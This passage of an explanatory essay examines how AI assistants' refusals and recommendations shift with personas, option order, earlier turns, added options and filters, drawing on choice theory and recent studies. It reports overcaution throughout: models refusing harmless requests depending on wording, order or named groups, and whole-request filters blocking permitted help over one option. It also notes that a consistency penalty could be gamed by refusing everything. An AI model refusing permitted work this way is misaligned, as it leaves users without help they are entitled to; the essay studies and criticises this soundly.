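Mentioning a group of people can also change how often a model refuses. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models how members of 15 groups would label a text, and gave them the same tasks without mentioning a group. When rating offensiveness, Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B almost never refused unless the prompt named a group. Naming one raised the refusal rate by 14.1 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 12.4 for Llama 2 13B. Six of the 16 models never refused, with or without a group in the prompt.

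The increase also depended on the group. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 8.3% for a Muslim person, compared with 5.6% for a Christian person and 4.3% for a man. The objection that a model shouldn't speak for a whole group might justify some refusals, but it doesn't justify these differences, because it applies to men as much as to Black people.

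The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and then the wording of the prompt. On average, models refused 14.7% of requests to rate offensiveness, but only 1.4% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, although Gemma 2 is an exception.

Refusals can also depend on how users describe themselves. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when a legal role or authority came before the request. A user's profession can be a good reason to respond differently, but one would expect a lawyer asking about a criminal case to get more help.

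The researchers then reworded the introductions and repeated the test on the English category with the most refusals. Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer introduction and 12 with the other. Apertus, another small model, refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Claiming authority raised refusals in every version they tested, but the size of the increase depended on the wording.

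### Earlier turns in the conversation

Jordan's experiments measured how earlier turns affect the answer to an identical question. Each of the 60 questions asked for an opinion on which institution of a certain type best fitted a criticism. Nine models received every question ten times in each of four settings. In one setting, the question had no earlier turns. In the others, it followed a neutral factual question about the same type of institution, the model's refusal of a larger version of the question, or its refusal of a large request on another topic. The larger version was a demand for an objectively correct ranking of every such institution.

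| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
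| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

*How often each model gave the requested opinion, from Jordan*

The neutral question made all nine models less likely to give an opinion, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. This is hard to justify, because a factual question about a type of institution gives the assistant no obvious reason to withhold an opinion it would otherwise give.

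Refusing the larger version had opposite effects on different models. When asked directly, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an opinion about equally often. After refusing the larger version, Opus 5 gave one in about two thirds of replies and Gemini in almost none. A refusal on an unrelated topic raised the rate of giving an opinion by 16.8 points for Opus 5 and 10.7 for Opus 4.5, and significantly lowered it for five other models.

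Jordan suggests that models tend to give replies consistent with what they have just written. A model that refuses to present a ranking as objective fact can still give an opinion without contradicting itself, and Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the larger version by offering to do something else. If this explanation is right, each conversation is internally consistent, but the answer to the same question still depends on what came before it. The evidence is indirect because Jordan studied only the models' replies, not their internal activity.

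The size of these effects is unlikely to be typical. Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts, so the questions were borderline for that model. On prompts from public test sets, no model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points.

### Variation between identical requests

Some of the changes that follow a rewording would have happened anyway, because a model's replies to the same prompt can vary. In Larsen's tests of small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B replied 20 times to each of 876 harmful prompts, and the outcome varied for 32% of them. For more than half of these, at least 16 of the 20 replies agreed. For the rest, which made up 14.3% of all the prompts, fewer than 16 agreed.

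With a different judge and five replies per prompt at each temperature, the share of prompts whose outcome changed between replies rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one.

The 32% figure is too high a baseline for a tester who gets one reply to each of two wordings and compares them. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, a test with 20 replies will produce a mix of refusals and answers about 64% of the time, but a test with two replies will do so only 9.5% of the time.

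Jordan's data give a rough idea of how much newer models vary. After running the public test sets once, Jordan resent each refused prompt four times, leaving out the sets of harmful requests. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the resent prompts got both a refusal and another kind of reply. Four replies reveal fewer changes than 20, and Jordan counted only replies on which two judges agreed, so the result doesn't show that newer models are more stable than Llama 3.1 8B.

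### What order effects mean for consistency tests

If order alone changes the assistant's response, the response is not a function of the menu. A menu is a set, so {TightRein, FreeRein} and {FreeRein, TightRein} are the same menu. A choice function gives that menu one response, but Opus 5.5 usually answered in one order and refused in the other. Contraction consistency and WARP compare choices from different menus, so they can't be applied when a single menu has no definite choice.

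Testers can deal with this by randomizing the order and averaging over it. For a menu A with n options, there are n! possible orders, and the probability of picking x is:

P(x | A) = (1 / n!) × Σ P(x | A in order o)

The sum runs over every order o. Three options have 6 possible orders and five have 120, so testers usually have to sample orders at random for longer menus.

If the order of options isn't randomized, an order effect can look like menu dependence. A tester might offer Opus 5.5 the safe option followed by the gamble and see a refusal rate of 1%. If the tester then added a third option and sorted the list alphabetically, the gamble could come first and the refusal rate could rise to 89%. The added option would appear to have caused a large violation of regularity. Earlier turns can create the same false impression, so each menu also needs its own conversation.

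Randomizing the order of the options doesn't remove every order effect, because adding an option changes how often each of the others comes first. An assistant that refuses unless the safe option is first would refuse for half of randomly ordered lists of two and two thirds of lists of three. This violates regularity, even though the assistant's choice doesn't depend on what the third option is. To check for this, testers can separately examine the lists where the added option comes last, since the original options keep their positions there. This assistant would refuse for half of those lists, the same share as with two options.

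Averaging can also make an assistant with no preferences look perfectly consistent. An assistant that always picks the first option will pick each of n randomly ordered options with probability 1/n. Adding another option leaves the odds between any two at 1 to 1, so the assistant satisfies both IIA and regularity even though it ignores what the options are. A consistency score from randomized lists is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how much the answers changed with order.

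## When a choice should depend on the options offered

Some violations of the consistency conditions are reasonable. Suppose a guest would rather go to an acquaintance's house for tea than stay at home. The acquaintance then offers cocaine as well, and the guest decides to stay at home. This violates contraction consistency, because the guest chooses to stay at home from the longer menu but not from the shorter one. But the guest has a good reason to change the decision, having learned something about the acquaintance from the offer.

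### What an added option can reveal

The example is Amartya Sen's. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He describes the menu in his example as having "epistemic value", meaning that the chooser can learn from it, as Bossert and Suzumura (2008) explain in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*.

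A refusal of a whole request because of one harmful option has the same form.

| Chooser | Shorter menu | Choice | Longer menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Tea, stay at home | Tea | Tea, cocaine, stay at home | Stay at home |
| Assistant with a whole-request filter | Ibuprofen, refuse | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen, oxycodone, refuse | Refuse |

The guest also violates regularity, since the probability of staying at home rises from 0 to 1 when the host adds an option.

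The assistant's choice has the same form as the guest's, but that doesn't show the assistant is right to refuse. The guest now has a reason to decline the tea itself, because accepting it means spending the afternoon with someone who offers cocaine to visitors. Ibuprofen is still as suitable for the user's headache as it was before the options changed.

An added option can also be a good reason to change a recommendation. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells a 1957 example by Luce and Raiffa. A customer orders fish when a restaurant offers only steak and fish, then switches to steak after learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails. The customer trusts only good restaurants to cook steak, and only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails. Similarly, a user choosing between two cameras might add an underwater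 model to the list. If one of the original two is waterproof, the assistant now has a reason to prefer it.

### Norms about how to choose

Some violations come from norms. In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the basket, but takes nothing when only one is left. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this case from the tea example, where the guest's wish to avoid drug users doesn't depend on the menu and the offer of cocaine is only evidence about the host. The rule "don't take the last apple" makes no sense unless you know what else is in the basket.

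Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, study a similar rule. The chooser takes the second-largest item if one item is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes one of the largest. A polite guest offered 80-gram and 100-gram slices of cake takes the 80-gram slice. If the host adds a 120-gram slice, the guest takes the 100-gram one. Xu (2007) describes a related norm of choosing the middle option and traces it to Confucius's teaching about striking a balance.

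The same rule can be bad elsewhere. Suppose an assistant never recommends the most expensive laptop on a list. It picks a £600 laptop over a £900 one, but switches to the £900 laptop when the shop adds one for £1,500. Taking a smaller slice leaves more cake for others, but only the shop gains from the assistant's restraint. A norm therefore justifies menu dependence only where the reason for the norm applies.

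Norms can also concern how the menu came about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an example by Gaertner and Xu in which a reader chooses the government's newspaper when many papers are available. The government then bans every paper except its own and one that supports it, and the reader stops reading newspapers in protest. For a similar reason, an assistant might help an employer choose among ten job applicants but decline to choose among the remaining five after learning that the employer had removed all the women.

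Baigent shows in *Choice, norms and revealed preference* (2007) that choices made under a norm may or may not fit a stable ranking, and recommends studying particular classes of norms. For example, a norm against recommending certain drugs causes no inconsistency if a filter enforces it by checking each option separately.

### Describing the options more fully

One reply to Sen is that the options in these examples are poorly described. Bossert and Suzumura distinguish "having tea at a place where cocaine is consumed" from having tea at a place presumed to be free of it. The guest prefers tea at a cocaine-free place to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea at a place where cocaine is consumed. When the host offers only tea, the guest doesn't know which kind of place it is and takes the chance. When the host also offers cocaine, the guest knows and stays at home, but still ranks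 the outcomes the same way.

They handle norms by listing forbidden pairs (S, w), where the chooser may not take option w from menu S. Choices then count as consistent if the chosen option ranks at least as high as every *permitted* option on the menu. When the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest's only permitted choice is to take nothing, so that choice reveals no preference between an apple and nothing.

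This method assumes that people never break the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango but would never take the last pear. Their method treats the circumstances of a choice as part of the option. For each option x, the observer decides whether choosing it from menu A is the same, in the respects that matter, as choosing it from menu B. If it isn't, the observer treats "x from A" and "x from B" as different options. "The last apple" and "an apple when others remain" can then have different places in one ranking, and a strong enough craving can outweigh the norm.

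But the method can make any set of choices look consistent. If the observer treats every menu as different, "ibuprofen from a list of two" and "ibuprofen from a list of three" are separate options that never appear together. No two choices can then conflict, and an assistant that picked a drug at random for each menu would pass. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that violations are logically impossible in this extreme case, so passing the test is not evidence of consistency. Sen similarly objected that if the description of an option changes with the menu, it is "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency" (quoted in Jullien 2013, *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*).

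Bossert and Suzumura conclude that the standard theory and Sen's criticism can coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that redescribing "tea" as two options supports Sen, because an observer has to know what the guest cares about before doing so. They are right, since someone who saw only the guest's two choices would have no grounds for the redescription. A violation therefore shows only that the listed options don't capture what the chooser cares about, that the chooser is inconsistent, or both.

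A tester can limit redescription by deciding which features matter before seeing any results. Suppose the tester decides that it matters whether a list includes someone else's prescription drug, but not how the drugs are ordered. The whole-request filter then passes the test, because refusal can rank below "ibuprofen from an ordinary list" and above "ibuprofen from a list with oxycodone". An assistant that changes its answer when the user reverses the list still fails.

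### A test for justified changes

To decide which features matter, we can ask whether the added option carries information about intent or risk that a reasonable judge would act on. A simple calculation makes this more precise. Let p be the probability that a user means harm. Suppose that helping such a user does harm H, and that helping any other user does good B. Refusing is better than answering when:

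p × H > (1 − p) × B

An added option changes p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user means harm are multiplied by this ratio:

P(option listed | user means harm) / P(option listed | user doesn't)

Suppose one user in 100 means harm, and answering that user does 20 times as much harm as answering any other user does good. Without the added option, the assistant should answer, because the expected harm (0.01 × 20 = 0.2) is less than the expected good (0.99). The added option justifies a refusal only if harmful users are at least about five times (99/20) as likely to list it as other users. These numbers are invented, and real ones are rarely known, but a tester would have to make an argument of this form.

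Suppose a user asks whether to pick a lock or remove a window pane to get into a house. Most people who ask this have probably locked themselves out. Then the user adds a third option, waiting until the owners leave for work. Hardly anyone locked out of their own home would suggest that, so the ratio is very high, and the assistant should refuse to help with any of the three.

A user who lists a friend's leftover oxycodone is more likely to be in pain and unaware of the danger. A careful pharmacist would warn the user against taking it and ask how bad the pain is, but would still give advice about ibuprofen. The harmful option signals risk, but that is a reason to reject only that option. An option-by-option filter therefore suits this request better than the whole-request filter that suits the question about the house.

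Two further checks can show whether an assistant is responding to what an option reveals or only to its presence in the list. The first is to withdraw the harmful option later in the same conversation. The guest probably wouldn't accept the invitation just because the host said to forget about the cocaine. If an assistant helps with the lock once the user deletes the third option, it probably wasn't reacting to what that option revealed. The second check is to give the same information in another way. An assistant that refuses because the house belongs to someone else should also refuse when the user says that directly and lists only the first two options.

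**An unrelated option.** Adding a garden hose to a list of painkillers provides no evidence about the user's intentions or health, so the ratio is about 1 and the answer should stay the same. By this test, the small shifts Rajput and colleagues found after adding unrelated labels are faults. But some options only look unrelated. If a shopping list also includes prenatal vitamins, the assistant has good reason to recommend paracetamol over ibuprofen, which doctors generally advise against in later pregnancy.

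Reversing the order of the options usually adds no information. Order can matter if the user says that the list runs from most to least preferred, or if the options are steps in a plan. Neither was true of the task in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1% of the time with one order and 89% with the reverse, so the order should not have affected its refusals.

The test depends on what a reasonable judge would *act on*, because some information shouldn't affect the answer even if it is statistically relevant. A judge might refuse on principle to treat users differently because of their race, regardless of crime statistics. Reasonable judges will disagree about borderline cases, such as a security researcher who adds an attack tool to a list of network scanners. The test is most useful for ruling out excuses in clear cases like the garden hose.

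### Stability and consistency across contexts

Mikaelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI systems in a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities. They use "stability" for a model's insensitivity to small changes, such as reordering or rewording, and "consistency" for similar behavior across larger changes, such as a different subject or a different person who stands to gain. They regard stability as highly desirable, but consistency in their sense may not be, since a doctor and a venture capitalist, for example, ought to take different kinds of risk.

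A model that is sensitive to context is harder to predict from tests because it behaves differently in each setting. But a very consistent model may be ignoring something important. Mikaelson and colleagues report that many leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were surprisingly insensitive to details such as legal constraints and treated each scenario as a purely numerical gamble. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to the subject, but its choices also varied more with order and wording, so some of that sensitivity may not reflect good judgment.

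The distinction also depends on which changes count as small. Mikaelson and colleagues added supposedly irrelevant sentences to their prompts, including one that said a financial adviser would review the answer. Someone could reasonably choose more cautiously knowing that. The sentence "It is a Tuesday" is a much safer test of stability.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly for context-dependence in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They describe behaviour as appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting, and say that communities maintain these norms by showing approval and disapproval. An assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. On this view, two products built on the same model can rightly give different answers to the same request.

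Leibo and colleagues contrast this with alignment, which they describe as trying to make an AI system do what a person intends. They think societies work even though people's goals conflict, because norms help prevent and settle disputes. But they acknowledge that norms are often arbitrary and can sustain bad behaviour, so an assistant that follows them perfectly may still do wrong.

Their theory also creates a difficulty for redescription. Some norms are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, and people can't state them precisely even though they agree on when someone has broken them. Bossert and Suzumura's method requires a list of everything the norm forbids. For an implicit norm, a tester would have to build that list from people's judgments of many individual cases.

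A tester can still look for consistency within one setting. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Kindergarten norms can't justify a kindergarten assistant discussing a battle when the user lists two stories but refusing when the user adds a harmless third.

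### Hard choices

Consistency tests usually assume that the chooser can rank any two options or treat them as equal, which decision theorists call completeness. (Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures something narrower.) *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses incommensurable options, where neither is better and they aren't equal either. The classic example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his mother.

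Philosophers use the small improvement test to tell incommensurable options from equally good ones. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a trip to Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one to Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If the trips are equally good, a €20 discount on the Lisbon trip should make the traveller prefer it. If the traveller still has no preference, the trips are incommensurable.

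Forcing a choice between such options can produce a cycle. The traveller might pick Lisbon over Barcelona, Barcelona over discounted Lisbon, and discounted Lisbon over full-price Lisbon. Each pick is reasonable by itself. A person could avoid the cycle by remembering the first pick and sticking to it, but an assistant can't do this if it gets each question in a new conversation.

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimizers can't recognize hard choices. Many combine their objectives into a single score, so any two options either tie or one scores higher. Others list the options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Lisbon and Barcelona would both be on that list, but so would preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, and choosing between those two isn't hard. Wang treats language models separately because they can weigh several objectives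 in words and reply that a choice is hard.

Such a reply can be better than picking an option. "It depends on whether you care more about cost or architecture" leaves the decision to the traveller, who bears the consequences. But the reply may also be an evasion. A tester could check by improving one option step by step. If the model still answers "it depends" when Lisbon is better in every respect, it is avoiding the question.

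A person can't always make the decision. Wang notes that self-driving cars have to trade off safety, comfort and progress at every moment, and argues that human oversight is insufficient in many such settings. People can resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference. Wang thinks an AI agent could do the same only if it had the autonomy to change its own objectives, and that the benefits and drawbacks of allowing this are unclear.

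### Consistency and good aims

The consistency conditions also don't restrict which ranking a system follows. Andrews stresses that a system can satisfy all the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty while its beliefs and goals are both "terrible". Andrews also cites Mazeika and others, who found that larger models mostly satisfied these conditions but sometimes had unappealing goals. Greater consistency could make a system with bad goals worse, since it would pursue them more reliably.

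An assistant can choose consistently and still respond badly. One that refuses every request is useless, but it satisfies contraction consistency, WARP and regularity because it always ranks refusal first. Even though it helps burglars, an assistant that recommends picking the lock whether or not the user mentions waiting for the owners to leave also satisfies contraction consistency across those two menus.

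## Ways to make refusals and recommendations more consistent

An application can avoid many menu effects by asking the model about only two options at a time, building a ranking from the answers, and taking every later recommendation from that ranking. Developers can also train the model to choose more consistently, change what its filters do, or keep better records of refusals.

### Building a ranking from pairs

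In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) tested the pairwise method for a car's voice assistant, which had to pick the object most relevant to a trip. If rain is forecast at the destination, for example, an umbrella matters more than a laptop.

The application asks about each pair twice, once in each order. An object wins if the model picks it both times. If the answer changes with the order, or the model replies "none", the pair counts as a tie. Each object then gets a score:

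score(x) = number of objects x beats + ½ × number of objects x ties with

The application calculates scores once, over every object it might offer, and the assistant recommends the highest-scoring object on each menu. Because an object has the same score on every menu, the choices satisfy contraction consistency.

That guarantee no longer holds when new options are added to the full set. Suppose a model picks ibuprofen over paracetamol, so ibuprofen scores 1 and paracetamol 0. The developer then adds two brands of naproxen, which tie with each other, beat ibuprofen and lose to paracetamol. Paracetamol now scores 2, each naproxen 1.5 and ibuprofen 1, so the assistant switches from ibuprofen to paracetamol. Such reversals happen only when the model's pairwise answers contain a cycle.

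Karnysheva and colleagues also tried treating all the objects in a cycle as tied. They compared both methods with simpler ones in 23 situations with 40 objects each, using the preferences of an imagined user.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with scores | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Pairs, with cycles merged into ties | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Pairs, with conflicts left in | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
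| Each object rated separately | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Whole list ranked at once | 0.94 | 0.83 | – |

*Share of the user's strict preferences that each method respected, in situations where it gave valid answers*

Ranking the whole list looks best for GPT-4, but the model produced a valid ranking in only 7 of the 23 situations. In most of the others, it left out some of the 40 objects. These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better.

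Merging the cycles put nearly all the objects into two groups, while the user's preferences formed three or four. Merging did best on another measure, which counts a reversed preference as one error and a wrong tie as half an error, but the lighter penalty favors rankings with many ties. With Llama 2, merging put almost all the objects in a single group and still beat the scoring method with GPT-4 (176.9 versus 241.5, where lower is better).

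The main drawback is the number of requests. Comparing every pair of n options in both orders takes n(n − 1) requests, or 1,560 for 40 options, and the application has to repeat the comparisons when the circumstances change. For example, a ranking of painkillers for healthy adults doesn't apply to someone with a stomach ulcer.

The method removes the effects of order and of third options, but the ranking still depends on how the application words the question. The method also forces the answers into one ranking even if the model has several. If a model's answers came from a single ranking plus random noise, and it picked a over b 70% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, it should pick a over c at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this condition than such noise could explain, so repeating the questions would not remove the conflicts.

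Pairwise requests can also reduce how much of a ranking a filter blocks. Ranking ten drugs takes 90 requests. If one of the drugs is oxycodone, a filter that blocks any request mentioning it will stop 18 of them, and the other 72 are enough to rank the remaining nine drugs. But splitting up a list can hide a good reason to refuse. A user who asks whether to pick a lock, remove a window pane or wait until the owners leave should get no help, but the request that compares only the lock and the window looks harmless. An application should therefore check the whole list for signs of bad intent before splitting it up.

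### Penalizing inconsistent answers in training

Andrews proposes training models with a penalty for inconsistent choices. The developer generates artificial choice problems, collects the model's answers and calculates how badly they conflict. The calculation uses only the model's answers, so nobody has to label them right or wrong. For purchases under a budget, the penalty is 1 − CCEI.

Andrews suggests a similar penalty for probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. At those odds, a trader could sell it a ticket for 30 cents that pays 50 cents if it rains, and another for 25 cents that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. The trader collects 55 cents and pays out 50 whether or not it rains. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which is 0.05 here. It is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are consistent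 with one another.

The developer can present each problem in several wordings and orders, and increase the penalty when the answers conflict. In principle, this would reduce wording and order effects that pairwise ranking can't address or can only work around. A second model could also search for problems that expose new conflicts.

Andrews didn't train a model this way. Some of the studies Andrews cites suggest that training can help. In one, Qiu and others greatly improved models' use of Bayes' rule by training them on a Bayesian model's predictions. But improvement on artificial budgets might not carry over to real recommendations.

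A model could also avoid the penalty without choosing well, for example by always spending the whole budget on the first good, which earns a CCEI of 1. If the calculation skipped refused problems, refusing all of them would also bring the penalty to zero, so the developer would need a separate penalty for refusing harmless problems.

Applying the idea directly to refusals is harder. A natural penalty would be the rise in a model's refusal rate when a harmless option is added to the menu, but someone would have to label which options are harmless and which are evidence of bad intent.

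### When preference training reverses a choice

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a third response to the comparisons can change which of the first two responses RLHF favours.

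They build on a proof by Siththaranjan and others that standard RLHF in effect ranks responses by Borda count, which adds up each response's wins against all the others. Suppose two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Wins with red and blue only | Wins with green added |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 6 |
| Green | – | 2 |

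Red overtakes blue, even though nobody has changed their mind about red versus blue, because all five people prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They used 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from these preferences. After RLHF with two colours, the model almost always answered blue, but when the data also included green, it almost always answered red.

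The same could happen with refusals. Suppose blue is a helpful answer, red a polite refusal and green a rude refusal. If five reviewers had the same preferences as above, adding rude refusals to the training data would teach the model to refuse politely, even though most reviewers prefer the helpful answer.

This failure of IIA concerns the responses in the training data, whereas the menu effects in earlier sections concern the options in a user's request. It can leave a model with the wrong preference, but it doesn't explain why the model would change its recommendation from one menu to the next. The effect should be weaker in practice, because developers usually limit how far RLHF can move a model from its earlier behaviour.

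As a replacement, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, a voting rule that gives each option a probability. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities π that no other set π′ beats on average:

Σ π(a) M(a, b) π′(b) ≥ 0 for every π′

The sum runs over all a and b. In the colour example, M(blue, red) and M(blue, green) are both 3 − 2 = 1. Blue beats each of the others, so it gets probability 1 with or without green. The researchers trained another copy of the model with a method that approximates this rule, and this copy answered blue in both cases.

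The advantage is less clear when people's preferences form a cycle. In another experiment, three people ranked the colours red-blue-green, green-red-blue and blue-green-red. The maximal lottery method gave each colour about a third of the probability, while RLHF settled arbitrarily on green. Equal probabilities represent the disagreement fairly, but a user who asked the same question twice would get different answers about two thirds of the time.

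A maximal lottery can also violate regularity. Two of these three people prefer red to blue, so when only red and blue are available, blue has probability 0. Adding green raises blue's probability to a third. Training that approximates maximal lotteries therefore doesn't guarantee the kind of consistency that economists test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that applied GARP tests to models trained with related methods.

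### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

Training the main model better does not change its separate filters. If a filter blocks a whole list because of one drug, the assistant will still seem inconsistent, however stable the model's ranking is. One solution is to have the filter correct only the part that triggered the block.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, for AI agents that drive or shop. They define a safety margin for each task, such as the shopper's budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. A monitor estimates the lowest margin the agent would reach if it took its proposed action and did its best to stay safe afterwards. If that estimate is negative, ReGuard replaces the action with a safer one.

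ReGuard learned in simulations from outcomes such as collisions and overspending. It uses a Llama model with about a billion parameters. In a driving simulation, it reached the goal safely 77.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In a shopping test with eight carts, the agent could remove at most five items to get under a $50 budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five.

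Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a filter that stopped the car when it detected danger. That filter had the fewest failures, but the car reached its goal no more often than with no filter. The low failure rate also overstates the filter's safety, because the simulation ended when the filter intervened, whereas a real car would still be moving.

ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well it could recover. The method also needs a fixed definition of safety and a realistic simulator. Simulating the consequences of medical advice is much harder than defining a budget.

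For text, in *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to turn bare refusals into refusals that offer a safe alternative by changing the model's internal activity while it writes. They first find a "refusal direction" by comparing the model's activity on harmful prompts it refuses with its activity on harmful prompts it answers. They find an "alternative direction" by comparing explained refusals, which include a safe suggestion, with short ones.

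When a request produces activity similar to the refusal direction, ALTSTEER adds both the refusal direction and the alternative direction to the model's activity. As the reply gets longer, it weakens the refusal direction and strengthens the alternative direction. A typical reply declines, then continues with "However, I can provide information on...".

| Model | Replies with a safe alternative | Share of alternatives that leaked harmful details |
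|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% → 61.1% | 8.6% → 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3% → 83.1% | 6.1% → 8.0% |

*Results on harmful prompts, before and after ALTSTEER*

Qwen already offered alternatives in most of its replies, which left little room for improvement. For Llama, leaks of harmful details increased more than the last column shows, because the number of alternatives also tripled. The share of all replies whose alternative leaked harmful details rose from about 2% (24.5% × 8.6%) to about 13% (74.6% × 18.0%). Performance on harmless prompts hardly changed. ALTSTEER also needs access to the model's internal activity, so customers who use a commercial model through an API can't add it themselves.

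Neither study tested choice consistency, and a helpful refusal can still violate it. For example, an assistant might recommend ibuprofen from an ordinary list, but suggest seeing a pharmacist when the list includes oxycodone. That is better than a bare refusal, but the assistant still no longer recommends ibuprofen. To satisfy contraction consistency, it would have to recommend ibuprofen in both cases, though it could also warn about the oxycodone.

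A fallback model can also answer requests that would otherwise be blocked. Anthropic lets developers choose up to three fallback models, so they can use the same one for every kind of flagged request, but its recommendations may still differ from the main model's.

Developers also have to check that the fallback is working. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the researchers expected Opus 4.8 to answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, but Fable 5 was the recorded model for all 1,945 refusals. They probably hadn't turned on the fallback, which is optional in the API.

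### Recording which layer refused, and why

Developers need to know which part of the system refused before they can choose a remedy. Mikaelson and colleagues had only a refusal code to help them identify the source of Claude Opus 5.5's order-dependent refusals. Anthropic's API can include a written explanation with a classifier's refusal, but the explanation can be blank.

A useful log would record the order of the options, the answer format, the interface, the model that answered, the layer that refused and any stated reason. Counting stop reasons would miss some refusals. According to Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals, a request that fails an input check returns an error code instead of a stop reason, and a person or another model has to read the replies to find refusals that the model wrote itself.

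The results also depend on how those replies are categorized. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a model classified replies as refusals, hedges or engagement. Anthropic's models looked less safe than they were because, when they responded to harmful prompts by directing users to support services, the classifier counted this as engagement. A separate category for safe alternatives would avoid that error and also show whether a method like ALTSTEER was working.

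Rules for handling disagreements between judges should also be public. When Jordan resent refused prompts to GPT-5.6 sol, the share with mixed outcomes ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan treated replies the two judges disagreed on.

The interface can make an even bigger difference. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. The model refused in all 15 runs on the web, but the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time through the API. A single refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.1 would therefore not accurately describe its behavior on either interface.

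*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate environments, is a good example of careful reporting. Four Claude models refused 3,696 requests, more than half of those they received, while the other 16 had no recorded refusals by their providers. The researchers logged Anthropic's stated reason for each refusal and confirmed that no fallback model had answered. They also calculated the four models' scores without the refused questions, but warned against comparing these with other models' scores, because each model's refusals had determined which questions it was scored on. They repeated their main comparisons without the four models and reached the same conclusions.

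Reporting results by answer format and option order requires more requests. With three options, testing two formats 100 times in each of the six orders takes 1,200 requests per menu. Reporting by layer adds no requests, because every reply already comes from some layer.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause of inconsistency | Ranking from pairs | Penalty in training | Corrective filter |
|---|---|---|---|
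| Order of the options | Removes it | Could reduce it if training varies the order | No effect |
| A third option changes the model's preference | Removes it for a fixed set of options | Could reduce it | No effect |
| Wording of the request | No effect | Could reduce it if training includes paraphrases | No effect |
| One harmful option blocks the whole list | Keeps the ranking of the other options | No effect on a separate filter | Removes it if the filter keeps the original recommendation |
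| A fallback model has a different ranking | No effect unless the ranking is already stored | No effect unless both models learn the same ranking | Avoids it if the main model still answers |

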